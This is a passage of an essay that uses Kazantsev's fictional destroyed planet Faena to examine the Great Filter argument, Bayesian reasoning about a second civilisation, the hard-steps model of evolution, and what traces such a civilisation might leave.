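### A much smaller war

A nuclear war could kill billions of people without releasing nearly enough energy to break up a planet. In *Nature Food* in 2022, Lili Xia and colleagues estimated the effects of a war in which the United States and Russia used 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons each, or 440 megatons in all. Smoke from the burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests for years, and more than five billion people could starve. Those warheads would carry less than a trillionth of the energy needed to break up Mars.

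Bethe made a similar comparison in 1946. After explaining why the ocean wouldn't catch fire, he wrote that there was an "immeasurably greater danger" that nations would fail to settle their differences before an atomic war broke out. In *Faeti*, war destroys both a civilisation and its planet, but a real war would need less energy to end a civilisation than to break up a planet. The planet would stay in its orbit with its oceans and mountains in place, and there would be no new asteroids.

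## What a self-destroyed neighbour would say about the Great Filter

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos why, with so many stars, nobody from any of them had visited Earth. The Great Filter argument, developed by Robin Hanson and Nick Bostrom, uses that absence to reason about humanity's future, and a dead civilisation on a neighbouring planet would make it much more worrying. Neither Hanson nor Bostrom mentions Kazantsev, but their reasoning is easy to apply to a real Phaeton.

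### Hanson's argument

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, starts with the path that lifeless matter would have to follow to become a civilisation visible across the universe. He lists nine stages and doesn't claim that the list is complete:

1. A suitable star system, with organic chemicals
2. Something that reproduces, such as RNA
3. Simple single cells
4. Complex single cells
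5. Sexual reproduction
6. Many-celled life
7. Tool-using animals with big brains
8. Humanity's present stage
9. An explosion of colonies across space

The last stage should be hard to miss. Life on Earth has spread into every niche it could reach, and a civilisation will spread even if only a few of its members want to leave. Hanson gives our descendants better than one chance in a thousand of starting such an expansion within a million years, a short time in astronomy. Colonists would visibly change the places they reached by using the matter and energy there. They might turn a star's asteroids into solar collectors, and Hanson points out that we would have noticed if anyone had rebuilt most of our asteroid belt.

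Astronomers see no such expansion. Ordinary physics accounts well for the stars and galaxies they observe, so apparently none of the billion trillion stars in the visible universe has produced an expansion that we could see. At least one step on the path must therefore be very improbable. Hanson calls the improbable step or steps the Great Filter.

The argument doesn't identify which step is the filter. If it comes early, humanity has already passed it and is merely rare. A late filter would lie between the eighth and ninth stages, and nearly every civilization that got as far as we have would fail. Hanson thinks most of the filter is probably in the evolution of life and intelligence, but he warns that the easier those steps were, the worse our prospects are.

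*Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity* (Verendel and Häggström, 2015) expresses this trade-off as a product. Let *N* be the number of planets in the observable universe that could support life, perhaps 10²². Let *p* be the chance that one of them reaches our stage, and *q* the chance that a civilisation at our stage goes on to become visible everywhere. The expected number of visible civilisations is *Npq*. Since we see none, *Npq* is probably not much more than 1, and *pq* not much more than 10⁻²². Evidence that *p* is large therefore suggests that *q* is tiny.

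### Life next door

In *Where Are They?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2008) hoped for this reason that space probes would find Mars sterile. If life had started independently twice in one solar system, it must have started many times across the galaxy, so the origin of life could not be the filter. Fossil bacteria would rule out only the first few steps as the filter. The fossil of something like a vertebrate, which Bostrom thought would be "by far the worst news ever printed on a newspaper cover", would rule out nearly all the steps behind us, and the ruins of an atomic war would be even worse news.

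We can't learn the same thing from our own existence. Anyone who asks how common intelligent life is must live somewhere it arose, even if it arose only once. Nothing guarantees that it also arose on the planet next door.

Some invented numbers show how much a second civilisation could matter. Take three hypotheses, all of which fit an empty sky if there are 10²² suitable planets:

| Hypothesis | Planets where life starts | Living planets that reach our stage | Belief beforehand |
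|---|---|---|---|
| Late filter | All | 1 in 1,000 | 10% |
| Life rarely starts | 1 in 10¹⁹ | 1 in 1,000 | 45% |
| Life rarely gets this far | All | 1 in 10²² | 45% |

Under either of the last two, the observable universe should contain about one civilisation like ours. Under the first, it should contain 10¹⁹, and practically none of them can ever expand.

Suppose that astronomers prove Faena existed and had inhabitants at our stage or beyond. Under Bayes' theorem, we multiply our prior probability for each hypothesis by the probability of this discovery if that hypothesis is true, then rescale the results to add up to 100 per cent. For the late filter, the product is 0.1 × 10⁻³, or 10⁻⁴. For the other two together, it is 0.9 × 10⁻²², or 9 × 10⁻²³. The late filter, which started at 10 per cent, is now more likely than the other two combined by about 10¹⁸ to 1.

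Almost all of this shift comes from the Faetians' mere existence. Verendel and Häggström note that the chance of finding an extinct civilisation at our level also includes the factor 1 − *q*, the chance that it failed. That factor is very nearly 1 if the filter is late, and a half if the filter is early and civilisations at our stage have, say, an even chance of expanding. Learning about the war would therefore only double the odds of a late filter.

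### Two planets, one origin

Odds of 10¹⁸ to 1 usually mean that a calculation has left something out. This one treats the two planets as independent, but impacts knock rocks off planets, and microbes inside the rocks might survive the trip to another. The astronomer Jason Wright points out in *Prior Indigenous Technological Species* (2017) that a single origin of life could have seeded the whole solar system this way.

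Hanson says that if life had spread between Earth and Mars, we would learn little from finding Martian microbes. We would learn more from finding a civilisation. The Faetians might have shared our first cells, but they would still have had to evolve complex cells and large brains, and then develop technology, on their own planet. So even with a shared origin, they would be evidence against the hypothesis that life rarely gets this far, though not against the hypothesis that life rarely starts.

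If there is one chance in ten that rocks carried life between the planets, the hypothesis that life rarely starts gives a second civilisation a probability of 0.1 × 10⁻³, or 10⁻⁴. The late filter then ends up at 69 per cent:

| Link between Faena and Earth | Late filter | Life rarely starts | Life rarely gets this far |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nearly 100% | Nearly 0 | Nearly 0 |
| One chance in ten that life crossed | 69% | 31% | Nearly 0 |
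| Life certain to cross | 18% | 82% | Nearly 0 |
| No human technology without the Faetians | 10% | 45% | 45% |

The last row is closest to the ancient-visitor hypothesis. If humans would never have developed technology without Faetian teachers, then any humans able to investigate their past would find those teachers in it, however rare civilisations are. The two civilisations would count as one case, and the discovery would not change any of the three beliefs. Even the war might add no evidence, because people taught by refugees will always find a disaster in their teachers' past.

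How far this applies to *Faeti* depends on what the Faetians contributed. Their prehistoric pupils had presumably evolved their own hands and brains, so most of the steps up to Hanson's seventh would still have happened twice.

The dates also suggest a connection. Earth took about 4.5 billion years to produce a technological species, and an unconnected planet could easily have done so a billion years sooner or later. The chance that it would do so within the three million years before us is only about three in a thousand. If Faena had broken up that recently, a link between the two histories would be worth taking seriously.

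Even if the planets were unconnected, the effect of finding life elsewhere on *q* would depend on whether the probabilities of the stages of development are independent. Verendel and Häggström divided that development into three stages: from dead matter to simple life, from there to us, and from us to visible expansion. When they treated the three probabilities as independent, finding life lowered the expected value of *q*, and finding a civilisation lowered it much more, under two quite different starting distributions. When they assumed that the universe is equally friendly or equally hostile to complexity at every stage, finding life raised the expected value of *q*.

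They think this last assumption is a bit too extreme. It is also less comforting than it sounds, because with 10²² planets and an empty sky, a second civilisation would raise the expected value of *q* from about one in five billion to about one in thirty million.

### Why one dead planet isn't a filter

A late filter has to stop nearly every civilisation, and one ruined planet is very weak evidence of that. Hanson allows that perhaps only one world in a million at our stage escapes nuclear war or ecological disaster, though he thinks this unlikely. If 10¹⁹ civilisations reached our stage, that survival rate would still leave 10¹³ free to expand, and the empty sky would be just as puzzling.

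Andrei Balabukha's Soviet story "Appendix" (1968) comes closer to the pattern. Its explorers find many worlds killed by war, whereas Kazantsev's Faena and Efremov's Zirda are single cases. But establishing a filter takes a very long survey. If one civilisation in seven survived, explorers would still have almost a one in twenty chance of finding twenty dead worlds in a row. To be reasonably sure that fewer than one in a million survived, they would need to find about three million dead worlds and no living ones. And explorers who can reach other worlds have so far survived whatever killed the rest.

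Astronomers can't yet make Balabukha's survey from Earth. In *Observational Signatures of Self-Destructive Civilisations*, Stevens, Forgan and O'Malley James (2015) calculated that the flash from all our nuclear weapons would have to be about eight astronomical units away, closer than Saturn, to look as bright as a relatively near gamma-ray burst. Fallout would make a planet's air glow for several years, and dust and smoke would darken it for perhaps a decade, so an astronomer would have to be looking at the right time. The galaxy could contain many planets like Zirda without our knowing.

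Kazantsev also specifies a cause, nuclear war, whereas the filter argument leaves the cause open. Bostrom's most likely candidate is a technology that virtually every advanced civilisation discovers and that almost always ruins it. Nuclear weapons may well meet the first condition, but it is harder to believe they meet the second, since humans have had them since 1945 and are still here. A late filter could equally be something nobody has invented yet, in which case a civilisation could get rid of every nuclear weapon and still be ruined.

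A filter only has to keep a civilisation from ever spreading. It doesn't have to destroy a planet or even kill anyone, and Bostrom's list of possible causes includes a permanent worldwide dictatorship. Faena's destruction therefore adds nothing to the argument, and no war could supply the energy for it.

The biggest difference is that some Faetians survive their war and reach Earth. Hanson says that for a war to be the Great Filter, it would probably have to come before a civilisation had spread across its solar system. Bostrom adds that a collapse followed by recovery doesn't count, because a species on a planet billions of years older than ours could have failed a thousand times and still have reached us long ago. He estimates that probes travelling at one per cent of the speed of light could colonise the galaxy in about twenty million years. If the Faetians' descendants or pupils on Earth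 ever do this, the war on Faena will have delayed them by a few million years.

Martynov's Phaetonians would be better news than either outcome, because they travelled from one star to another, which a late filter is supposed to make almost impossible.

### How much there is to explain

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) doubt that the empty sky needs a special explanation. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, they say the puzzle comes from multiplying single best guesses. In their simplest example, nine unknown probabilities each lie between 0 and 0.2. If you use 0.1 for all nine, the product is one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should contain about 100 civilisations, and the chance of finding none is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. If you instead let each probability vary over its whole range, the galaxy is empty 21 per cent of the time.

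The real uncertainties are far larger. Sandberg and colleagues think estimates of how often life starts should span at least 200 orders of magnitude. With their ranges for the other factors, the chance that we are alone was 52 per cent for the galaxy and 38 per cent for the observable universe before anyone looked for other life.

They then asked which of their estimates we should revise, given that we see no sign of other civilisations. Depending on the kind of evidence they used, the median estimate of how often life starts fell by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷. The median estimate of how long a civilisation lasts fell by at most a factor of two. So the silence is only weak evidence that civilisations destroy themselves. Even if 99 per cent of them did, that would hardly help to explain the silence.

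This is a good reply to anyone who worries about a late filter only because of the silence. It would be much less reassuring if Phaeton had been real. Sandberg and colleagues say that their conclusion could change if the uncertainty about the past steps shrank to less than seven orders of magnitude. A second civilisation that arose independently on a neighbouring planet would probably shrink it that far.

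A more recent dispute is about the past steps. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that the time humans took to appear was comparable to the Sun's whole lifetime. He inferred that our evolution involved one or more "hard steps", each expected to take longer than the time available.

Hanson illustrates the idea with a burglar who has an hour to open five locks by trial and error. On average, the locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. In the rare cases where the burglar opens all five in time, the last two take about 0.24 hours each, although one is ten times harder than the other, and about 0.24 hours remain. Hard steps should therefore look evenly spaced, with the last one fairly close to the deadline, and Earth's history roughly fits this pattern.

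In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) suggest that intelligent life may have evolved without any improbable "hard steps". In their account, Earth's surface was at first unsuitable for complex cells and for animals, and each appeared after the environment had changed enough to allow it. They argue that a step may have happened several times, with all but one of the lineages dying out, though biologists often take it to be improbable because it seems to have happened only once. Early humans may have "pulled up the ladder" by keeping other lineages from following them. They present this as a testable alternative to Carter's model and don't claim to have refuted it.

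Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, defends hard steps but needs fewer of them. He accepts that the environment caused long delays, such as the one between the start of oxygen-producing photosynthesis and the buildup of oxygen in the air. With such delays in the model, two or three hard steps are enough to account for the timing. Watson thinks oxygen-producing photosynthesis is a good candidate for one, and that the origin of complex cells might be another. He leaves open whether life itself starts easily. Where the filter lies was still unsettled when *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) reviewed the question.

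If Mills and colleagues are right, a planet like Faena could have produced people without much luck. That would rule out the early steps that Hanson hopes are the filter, and so make a late filter more likely for anyone who agrees with him that the empty sky implies one. Mills and colleagues reply that most people who search for signals aren't puzzled at finding none, because they have searched so little. This is fair about radio signals, and the failure to detect them barely changes the estimates of Sandberg and colleagues either. But Hanson's case rests mainly on the lack of colonies, which raises Sandberg and colleagues' estimate of the chance that we are alone in the galaxy from 52 per cent to 99.6 per cent.

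### What the Faetians would have left

Wright asks what an earlier technological species in the solar system might have left behind. On Earth, weather destroys most exposed metal within centuries or millennia, while structures like the Great Pyramids might last for tens of thousands of years. Worked-out deposits of coal or iron might remain recognisable to geologists for millions of years. After about a billion years, the Earth's moving plates would have buried nearly everything.

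Faena would be an easier case because it would have broken up so recently. A few refugees on Earth might leave nothing that anyone could find, but a spacefaring people could have built bases elsewhere. Wright thinks the best places to look are under the surfaces of Mars, the Moon and the asteroids, where structures would be safe from wind and small impacts. Nobody has searched these places thoroughly.

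Nuclear activity would leave the most durable trace. Wright notes that it creates unnatural mixtures of isotopes, which could remain obvious essentially for ever. Meteorites from Faena might well contain such mixtures, but no known meteorite contains bomb debris. Some contain xenon from split plutonium atoms, but those atoms were plutonium-244, which formed naturally before the solar system did.

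*Faeti* is no evidence about the filter, because Kazantsev could have written it whether the universe was full of civilisations or had only ours. The absence of a real Faena is very weak evidence. In the example with three hypotheses, the chance under the late filter that the next planet would never have had a civilisation was 999 in 1,000. Learning that it never did lowers belief in a late filter from 10 per cent to 9.99 per cent.
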